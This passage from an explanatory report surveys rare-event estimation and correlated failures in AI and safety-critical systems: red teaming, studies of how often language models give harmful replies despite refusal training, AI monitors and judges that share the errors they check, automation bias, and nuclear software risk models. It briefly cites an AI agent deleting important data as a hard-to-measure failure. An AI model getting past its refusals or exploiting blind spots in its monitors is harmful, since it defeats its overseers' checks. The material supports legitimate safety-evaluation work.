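The random changes must follow the operational profile, so that a rare kind of walk does not become common just because the simulator can produce it. Six stages take about 6,000 runs. If the runs within each stage were independent, the relative error would be √(6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)), or 23 per cent, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 32,000 runs. The real error is larger because many runs in the later stages descend from the same few encounters. Even so, 6,000 plain runs would have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing any collisions.

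This method can also miss collisions involving a child behind a parked bus. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the first 1,000 encounters includes such a child, and small changes to a pedestrian's walk will never add one. Each later stage still finds its 100 closest encounters, so the calculation runs normally but estimates only the probability of the other collisions.

The method also needs a score that rises gradually as the system approaches failure, and some failures have no such score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes important data. An observer can tell whether the data are gone, but no natural scale measures how close the agent came to deleting them.

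### Searches that find failures without measuring their frequency

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. A reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's sudden change of pace. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances. Engineers first applied the method to systems that prevent aircraft collisions. In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system misbehave, such as a request worded to get past a language model's refusals.

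Both methods produce examples of failure that developers can use to fix the model. But if a red team breaks a model in 30 of 100 attempts, that rate depends on the team's skill as well as the model's weakness, and it does not measure how often ordinary users would see the failure.

A search can still improve an estimate. If adaptive stress testing found the child behind the bus, the developer could include more buses in the importance sampling tests and get close to the true figure of two in a million. Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that any red-teaming method can supply the test inputs for importance sampling if analysts can calculate p(x)/q(x) for them. Most red-team results do not meet this condition, because a person who invents requests usually cannot say how probable each one was.

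### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, studied this problem in very small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed each model random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated the probability that a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice for what comes next. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model. To get reference values, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution. A one-in-a-billion token would be the top choice only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens were rough.

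Two of the methods used importance sampling, using the model's gradients to find input changes that would favour the target token. The other two recorded the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, without searching for an input that produced the token. They then fitted a distribution to these values and calculated how much of that distribution lay in the region that would produce the token. The better of these two split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates.

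Importance sampling fails if nobody can find a failing input, so Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that fit distributions to a model's activations. For example, if a program scrambles its input with a secure hash function, finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to calculate by treating the scrambled values as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searches over inputs often find nothing for the rarest targets and return zero, while the fitted distributions tend to overestimate rare events because uncorrelated parts of an activation need not be independent.

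Later studies mostly fix the request and estimate how often the model's randomly generated replies go wrong. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

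To estimate these probabilities with fewer replies, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model. They calculated the difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added it to the activations as the model wrote. They sampled replies from this unsafe version and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe version was. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, for harmful-output probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weak at that level, because 10,000 plain replies would contain only about one harmful reply. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Another language model judged which replies were harmful.

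To test much rarer events, Yang and colleagues chose ones whose probability they could check. For example, the event might be a certain word appearing somewhere in a 50-token continuation. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token at each step, so they could work out how likely the word was even if it never appeared. They trained a copy of the model to produce the word more often, with a penalty for unnecessary departures from the original, and then used the copy for importance sampling.

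In tests on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, the method needed about 1,100 continuations to estimate probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million to within a factor of ten in 95 per cent of attempts. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy reduced this advantage, but the method still used about 950 times less computation overall. For more common events, the training could take more computation than it saved. When three ordinary words had to appear in any order, which happened in 0.7 per cent of continuations, the method used about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling.

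The main weakness is the training signal. A researcher can train the copy to produce a particular word by raising that word's probability, but most harmful behaviour has no comparable signal. If the signal favours only some of the ways to fail, the copy will rarely produce the others. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check for a few very large weights can then give a good result, because the missing failures never appear in the sample.

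*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a complete text and makes small edits, accepting or rejecting each one so that the texts move towards a high score. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Small edits can leave the search stuck among similar texts.

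Liu and colleagues use a method related to subset simulation. They start many replies at once, pause them at intervals, and sort the unfinished replies into groups that seem about equally likely to end badly. Each group then gets the same number of copies, which share the group's original probability, so the method samples rare but risky beginnings more often without distorting the overall estimate. In a test on toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping the replies by how toxic they already were made the method less efficient than plain sampling, and grouping them at random gave an estimate of zero in 91 per cent of attempts. The reference value came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it had an error of nearly 30 per cent.

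If a company revises its safety rules, it could reuse old samples from Liu and colleagues' staged method more safely than samples from two importance sampling methods. Liu and colleagues generated stories to estimate the probability of one level of toxicity, then reused them with a lower threshold, which raised the reference probability from 0.00004 to 0.0003. The staged method's estimates were within 15 per cent of the new reference. The importance sampling methods, whose test distributions suited the original definition, gave estimates about 60 per cent too low.

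### Projecting the tail to deployment

All these estimates for random replies apply to a single request, while a deployed model receives many different ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict the worst request in a large deployment from a small test set. They first measured each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Then they fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it. If Q(n) is the probability that only 1 request in n exceeds, the fitted relationship is

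−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k come from the fit. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. In practice, the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. With invented figures for a test of 1,000 requests:

| Rarity of the request | Elicitation probability | How obtained |
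|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or 0.002 | Projected |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or 0.017 | Projected |

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Of the forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value and 34 per cent were too low. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude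 and was too low 72 per cent of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without writing replies. In a smaller trial with real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The longest projections covered about three orders of magnitude. A developer who goes from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would be projecting across six orders of magnitude, and these results do not show whether the line stays straight that far.

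A projection can also miss a whole group of failures. Suppose 1 request in 50,000 is in a language in which the model almost never refuses. A test of 1,000 requests has a 2 per cent chance of including one, and if it includes none, the line through the ten highest scores may still appear to fit perfectly. Jones and colleagues assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and did not test what happens when the distributions differ, as they would if attackers adapted to the model.

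Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, measured 30 per cent of the resulting requests with importance sampling, and used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent. The prediction was fairly accurate, but the random split made it easier than it would be for new subjects, because nearly every request in the larger group had a rewording in the smaller one.

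The rewordings also show why an estimate for one request is a poor basic event for a fault tree. One harmless-looking rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply from 0.00000014 to 0.0014. If 1 user in 1,000 chose the second wording, those users would contribute 0.0000014 to the average, ten times as much as everyone who used the first. A few wordings may therefore account for most of the average that the analyst needs.

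### The gap between the simulator and the world

For a vehicle, all of these runs take place in a simulator, and the error range covers only sampling error. More runs bring the estimate closer to the simulated shuttle's collision probability, which may differ from the real shuttle's.

Some errors in the simulator are easy to correct. If weather records show that fog is present in 1 encounter in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the developer can recalculate the weights and double the estimate without any new runs. But if the detector works less well in real fog than in simulated fog, so that the shuttle hits 1 pedestrian in 20 instead of 1 in 100, the estimate is five times too low and reweighting will not reveal the error. Feng and colleagues reduced the gap between simulation and reality by driving a real automated car on a test track while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. The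 car's brakes and steering were real, but the dangerous manoeuvres around it were still simulated.

Developers can check the simulator against road data for events that are common enough to observe. A fleet of 100 shuttles has 1,000 encounters a year. In subset simulation, about 100 of these would reach the first threshold, about 10 the second and about 1 the third. Developers could use the fleet's records to check whether real near misses occur as often as simulated ones at the first two thresholds and, after several years, at the third. The last three stages, which reduce the estimate by a further factor of 1,000, would still depend on the simulator alone.

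Analysts can test a language model's reply to a single prompt by running the model itself, but longer conversations require a simulator because each reply affects what the user writes next. Angell and colleagues suggest using a simulated user, but its responses would have to resemble those of real users, including users who lead the model into rare failures. Testing agents that use tools also requires a simulated computer environment, and errors in that environment can affect every later step.

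## Failures that the AI shares with its backup or monitor

Even a perfect estimate of how often the shuttle's detector misses pedestrians is not enough to calculate how often the shuttle hits them. The radar brake makes collisions 100 times rarer only if it fails independently of the detector. If the brake always failed when the detector missed, it would prevent no collisions, and a collision frequency that assumed independence would be 100 times too low. Testing the detector and brake separately would not reveal this error, which is larger than most errors in estimating a single probability.

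### The shuttle in fog

Suppose 5 per cent of encounters happen in fog. In fog, the detector misses 1.5 per cent of pedestrians, and the radar brake fails 10 per cent of the time because moisture collects on its sensor and the road is wet. Both work better in clear weather, by enough to keep their average failure rates the same as before.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Radar brake fails | Both fail, per encounter |
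|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5% | 1.5% | 10% | 0.05 × 0.015 × 0.1 = 0.000075 |
| Clear | 95% | 0.026% | 0.53% | 0.95 × 0.00026 × 0.0053 = 0.0000013 |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.000076 |

The true figure is 7.6 times the 0.00001 obtained by multiplying the averages. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles would have a collision about every 16 months instead of every ten years. Fog accounts for 98 per cent of the joint failures but is present in only 1 encounter in 20.

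The operator could have tested the detector on 3,000 pedestrians and the brake on 300 demands, measured both averages correctly, and seen no sign of the problem. Checking the joint probability of 0.00001 directly would take about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly concludes that, at the very low failure rates aircraft need, experiments cannot justify assuming that a program and its separately written backup fail independently.

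An analyst who knows about the fog can make it the first branch point of the event tree. The shuttle meets 0.5 pedestrians a year in fog and 9.5 in clear weather, and multiplying within each branch and adding the results gives the correct total of 0.00076 collisions a year. This works for any shared cause the analyst has thought of and can measure. But fog varies in density, so the same problem can recur within the fog branch, and low sun or heavy rain may need their own branches.

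Adding more backups of the same kind helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. A second radar brake that fails 1 time in 100 overall but 1 time in 10 in fog makes collisions only about ten times rarer, because nearly all the joint failures happen in fog. If its failures were independent of the others, it would make collisions 100 times rarer.

### The covariance formula

Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that two safeguards fail under condition x, and p(x) the probability of that condition. If the two fail independently once x is fixed,

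P(both fail) = Σ p(x) × a(x) × b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together across conditions. For the shuttle, it is 0.000066. Adding the product of the averages, 0.00001, gives the 0.000076 in the table.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived a special case of this formula for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. They imagined a large population of programmers and let θ(x) be the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. For two programs drawn at random from this population,

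P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two teams that have no contact can still write programs that fail together, because the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose 1 input in 100 causes 10 per cent of programs to fail and the other inputs cause no failures. The average program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 1 in a million. In fact they both fail on 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). Voting can even make failure more likely. On an input that 60 per cent of programs get wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

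Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs produced by different methods, each with its own pattern of hard inputs. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if one method does well where the other does badly. Suppose the shuttle had a backup that, like the radar brake, failed 1 time in 100 overall, but only 1 time in 500 in fog. The probability of a joint failure would fall to 0.000004 per encounter, less than half the figure for independent safeguards, because the backup would fail mostly in clear weather, when the detector rarely fails.

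### Programs written separately

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more, and the researchers compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

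Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities shared faults. One task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of geometry. They limited their conclusion to this application and did not say that multiple versions were useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight &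 Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the test with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. Two or more of those 48 failed on the same test in 429 of a million further tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The specification involved the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

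Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted how often at least two were wrong. Failures per million tests averaged 387 for a single program and 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419, so voting protected well against one bad program. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group average would have been about 0.3.

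### The beta factor

For hardware, analysts have a standard correction for common cause failures. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If each component fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose the shuttle had two identical radar brakes, each failing 1 time in 100, and β were 0.05. The probability that both fail from a shared cause would be 0.0005, and the probability that both fail separately would be about 0.00009. The total, about 0.00059, is roughly six times the 0.0001 we would get by assuming the brakes fail independently.

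Analysts estimate β, or one of several related parameters, from records of past failures. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes these records as sparse and open to interpretation, and calls the resulting estimates too generic for a particular plant. For a pair of emergency diesel generators, the industry estimates that a fraction of 0.0138 of failure events involve both. At that rate, fewer than one of the 52 generator failures in the database the paper used would involve both generators.

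They tried to fill the gap by simulating the causes. They modelled a brass coupling in the generators' oil system, which vibration can crack, and the crews that inspect and repair it. The simulated figure for the coupling was 0.0023. The chance of an imperfect repair contributed most to its uncertainty, which makes sense because the same crews and procedures serve both generators. The coupling accounted for 1 of the 52 failures, so the new figure lowered the overall estimate by only 1.6 per cent.

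Trained models have no comparable record, and the hardware figures are a poor substitute. Two identical pumps wear out at different times, so most of their failures do not coincide, but two copies of one image classifier make the same mistake whenever they receive the same image, so β is 1 for that kind of failure. For two different networks, β could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it also depends on the operational profile. If fog were present in 20 per cent of the shuttle's encounters instead of 5 per cent, the joint failure probability would rise fourfold, even if neither safeguard changed. Retraining the detector could change the figure again. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have adapted common cause analysis to conventional software, but analysts of such software can at least inspect the code that two programs share.

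### Language models with the same wrong answers

Companies that use language models often ask a second model to check the first, or take a vote among several. This helps less the more the models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

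Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models would give the same wrong answer, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the remaining models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would coincide anyway. For an operator, these coinciding errors are still part of the danger, whatever causes them.

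Kim and colleagues also found that, on the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a basic architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after allowing for these factors. Buying a second model from another company therefore removes only part of the overlap, and the errors of two leading models may be more alike than those of two mediocre ones.

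*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible reasons. Some of that correlation would exist between any competent forecasters, since a surprising event makes all of them wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks of a different kind, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. With so few tasks, the true value for Claude and Gemini could easily be zero or as high as 0.35, but even that is well below the forecasting figures. An analyst therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on one kind of task applies to another.

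Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often the whole group fails together. The preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 per cent. No vote or choice among the models' answers could have got those 17 problems right. The count is small, so the 95 per cent interval for the shared failure rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, and any mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. Even so, a fault tree with several models under one AND gate needs a measurement of how often they all fail together, because the pairwise correlations do not determine it.

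### Models that check other models

A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the AI will approve them. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using each model as a judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when they matched its own. The overstatement was greatest for models from the judge's own developer or family.

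Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a known answer, the Llama model did better, at 51 per cent against 41. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

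Suppose the billing service from the earlier sections makes a serious error in 2 conversations out of 1,000. The company adds a second model that reads every reply, and in trials it catches 80 per cent of the errors that testers planted. At that rate, 0.4 errors per 1,000 conversations would get past it. But people wrote the planted errors, and the monitor may misread the tariff in the same way as the service. If it therefore catches only 40 per cent of the service's own errors, 1.2 per 1,000 conversations will get through, three times as many. The company needs to measure the monitor's catch rate on a collection of the service's own errors, which a human expert has to identify.

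### The human supervisor

Many designs rely on a person as the last safeguard, like the physicians who review the network's output in the hospital fault tree. The tree's AND gate should use the probability that a physician overlooks an error after seeing the network's wrong answer. This probability may be higher than the physician's error rate when working alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for independent evidence. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, distinguishes two kinds of error. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they may follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it. In one study he cites, trainee doctors read heart traces correctly 57 per cent of the time on their own, and 48 per cent of the time with a system that researchers had altered to give wrong answers. The reviewer's failure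 probability at the AND gate would then be 0.52 rather than 0.43, so the review would only about halve the risk. This dependence is still much weaker than the shuttle's in fog.

Bad advice can lower accuracy more than good advice raises it. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 American states, accurate AI assistance raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased assistance lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased system also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the improvement over biased advice without explanations could have been due to chance. Pilots have also misjudged how they would respond to a false automated alert. They had said they would not shut down an engine because of one, but they did so in a simulator.

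Most of this evidence comes from decisions made in seconds or minutes, and Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from slower work such as nuclear safety reviews. He expects a different problem among reviewers with more time, who may gradually stop checking an AI that has been right for months and lose the skill to check it.

A better detector could then make the shuttle more dangerous. Suppose a remote supervisor watches the video and catches 80 per cent of the pedestrians that the detector misses, so both miss 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 of all pedestrians. The developer then halves the detector's miss rate. The supervisor now sees so few mistakes that her attention drifts, and she catches only half of them. The combined miss rate rises to 0.0005 × 0.5 = 0.00025. These numbers are invented, but they show why an analyst should measure the supervisor's catch rate again after each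 improvement to the AI.

Adding a second supervisor may not help much. In an experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Training in which the automation deliberately fails reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. People who felt personally accountable for the outcome made fewer errors of both kinds, while a duty to follow procedures was less effective.

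### Which kinds of diversity help

The most detailed measurements for AI come from code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, put the rest into groups, and chose each group's output by vote. On average, single programs solved 88 per cent of problems completely, and groups of five solved 91 per cent. That gain was 44 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three did almost as well as groups of five.

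The table compares their results for groups of five with the other studies that separated similar pairs or groups from different ones.

| What varied | Measure | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Share of the independent gain achieved (Nogueira and colleagues) | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | Share of the independent gain achieved (Nogueira and colleagues) | 37% | 44% |
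| Style of prompt | Share of the independent gain achieved (Nogueira and colleagues) | 42% | 44% |
| Coding agent | Faulty pairs that failed on exactly the same tests (Ron and colleagues) | 65% | 55% |
| Model family | Correlation of errors on mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Using different models helped most, and rewording the prompt hardly helped. But the groups of five from a single model solved more problems, 94 per cent against 91, even though voting improved their results less. This is probably because the strongest models supplied most of the programs that passed the basic tests. A company that replaces a good model with a weaker one to add diversity may therefore lose more than it gains. Chen similarly found that combinations rarely beat the best single model, although a varied group did better than a uniform one of the same quality.

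Some pairs of models make much better backups for each other than others do. Nogueira and colleagues scored the overlap in failures between models, with 0 meaning independence. The average pair scored 2.04, two weak models scored 2.40, and the best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39, partly because the score grows with the number of tests and there were more edge-case tests. As ordinary correlations, the two averages are roughly 0.7 and 0.8. A company that chooses its backup by comparing errors on typical inputs will therefore tend to overestimate its protection on edge cases.

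## How nuclear plants model software and learned controllers

American nuclear plants are gradually replacing their analog controls with digital ones that run software, and risk analysts have struggled for decades to include this software in their fault trees. In 1997 the National Research Council listed common cause failures in software and the lack of a suitable risk assessment method among the obstacles to digital controls, according to *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021). Learned components should be even harder to model because they have no complete specification or readable code.

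### Why digital controls are hard to include in a risk model

Digital controls have far fewer recorded failures than pumps. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) cites a Brookhaven National Laboratory search of the safety-significant events that plants reported to the NRC from 2005 to 2015. The search found 97 events involving digital systems, about nine a year nationwide, spread over many kinds of equipment. Only 18 were confirmed or potential common cause failures.

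Engineers also describe these failures inconsistently. For the same event, one might record that a task hung, another that a processor crashed, and a third that a module stopped communicating. Liu, Ma and Lane reviewed the existing classification schemes and found no consensus on which to use.

Hardware and software also depend on each other. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) explains that an analog circuit typically performs one function, whereas digital systems often run several on shared computers with common software modules. One fault can therefore disrupt functions that a fault tree shows as separate. Timing also matters, but an ordinary fault tree does not represent it. Earlier NRC studies used Markov models, which calculate how a system moves from one state to another. These captured more interactions,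 but they required too much computation for large systems, and analysts had few data on how often software fails.

### The 2026 review of operating experience

Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC examined whether plant records could supply the missing failure rates. Liu, Ma and Lane searched the NRC's event reports and a broader industry database that includes less serious problems.

| | NRC event reports | Industry database |
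|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016–2023 | 1997–2023 |
| Records they started from | 1,580 | 2,104 |
| Digital failures | 43 | 636 |
| Related to hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Related to software | 20 | 178 |

In the industry database, 31 failures involved both hardware and software, so they appear in both rows. The 636 are only potential digital failures, because many descriptions were vague and reviewers had to use their judgement.

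The share of NRC event reports involving digital systems rose from 1.37 per cent in 2016 to 5.56 per cent in 2023. With only about five such events a year, chance could explain part of the rise, and plants may also have installed more digital equipment. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips (rapid shutdowns), about 5.6 per cent of all unexpected trips in the period. An unexpected trip is an initiating event in a PRA, so a faulty digital control can start an accident sequence as well as fail to stop one.

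The industry database lists no cause for 433 of the 489 hardware failures and 109 of the 178 software failures. Where the cause is known, ageing was the most common cause of hardware failures, while programming, configuration and setpoint errors repeatedly caused software failures. Liu, Ma and Lane warn that the known causes may not represent the rest.

The database also contains 127 failures of central processing units in 27 years, but this count is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the records do not consistently show how many processors the plants had or how long they ran. Each processor would fail about once in 210 years if there were 1,000 of them, or about once in 2,100 years if there were 10,000. The most frequent failures also do not necessarily matter most for safety. Radiation monitors and plant process computers account for 53 per cent of the failures, but many of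 these devices only provide information. Liu, Ma and Lane conclude that the records can help analysts choose which failures to put in a fault tree, but cannot yet support routine estimates of how often digital components fail.

### From a hazard to a software failure probability

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a framework for estimating these probabilities without a long failure record. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a digital reactor trip system, which drops control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. The system has four divisions, each with its own processors. The analysis goes through these steps:

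1. Draw a fault tree for the hardware, with "the reactor fails to trip" at the top.
2. Diagram which parts send commands to which others, including every redundant part, and use STPA's four questions to find unsafe commands.
3. Add the relevant unsafe commands to the fault tree as software failures. A trip signal sent when nobody needs one does not belong in this tree, but a missing signal does.
4. Group identical components and add basic events for failures they could share.
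5. Find the minimal cut sets, looking especially for any single failure that disables the whole system.
6. Estimate a probability for each basic event and calculate the probability at the top.
7. Put the result into the plant's event trees and recalculate the core damage frequency.

For step 6, when software has little or no test record, the laboratory uses a method called BAHAMAS, which assumes that software failures originate in human mistakes during development. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Analysts list the development tasks, estimate the chance of a mistake in each, and assess how well reviewers would catch it. They combine these estimates into a failure probability using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability on each link. They then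 use a beta factor to divide that probability between individual and shared failures.

The trip system's bistable processors compare sensor readings with safety limits. Zhang and colleagues report a probability of 0.000155 that the software in one processor fails individually, 0.000023 that it fails in all the processors of one division, and 0.0000085 that it fails in all four divisions. These are rough estimates based on assumptions about people's work, not measurements from running the software.

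A second method, ORCAS, uses the defects that testers find during development. Researchers read roughly 1,000 defect reports to estimate how often each type of defect leads to each type of unsafe command. For timing defects, the most likely type of unsafe command had a probability of 0.52, with an uncertainty of 40 per cent. Some rarer combinations had uncertainties above 100 per cent, which Shorthill and colleagues attribute partly to differences in how people judge and fix defects. The group has since used a language-processing program to classify the reports more consistently.

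### The effect on core damage frequency

In a computer model of a generic pressurised-water reactor, Zhang and colleagues replaced an older two-division analog system with the digital trip system. They then recalculated the core damage frequency for one initiating event, a general plant transient (a disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down).

| | Analog | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Trip system fails, per demand | 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ |
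| Core damage after a failed trip, per year | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Core damage in other sequences, per year | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total, per year | 1.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The new system reduced the total by 40 per cent. The results fit a simple formula, in which q is the probability that the trip system fails:

core damage frequency = 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.143 × q

The factor of 0.143 combines the frequency of transients with the chance that the plant's other defences also fail. Even a perfect trip system would leave a frequency of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, so further improvements to the software could reduce the new total by at most 28 per cent.

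Zhang and colleagues found that software contributed little to q, the failure probability of the whole trip system. The main contributor was a mechanical fault that stops the control rods from dropping. But their estimate for a software failure in all four divisions, 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, is nearly seven times q. If the fault tree used this figure, it must also include another way to trip the reactor when all these processors fail. Otherwise, q would be about 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the core damage frequency about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, well above the analog result. The benefit of the upgrade therefore depends on whether this other way is available and free of the same fault. Zhang and colleagues left a full treatment of the uncertainty for later work.

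BAHAMAS and ORCAS do not suit learned components, because both trace failures to mistakes in designing or writing the program, and a neural network can produce a wrong output even when no one made such a mistake.

### Scoring each prediction by its training data

For learned components, Shorthill and colleagues describe a separate method called DARE, which scores each prediction while the system is running. Three of them, Chen, Bao and Dinh, also addressed the subject in a journal article, *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions used in nuclear power plant instrumentation*. The method assumes that a network is more trustworthy when its training data include similar cases. The score is

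score = Q × (1/N) × Σ K, summed over N nearby training examples

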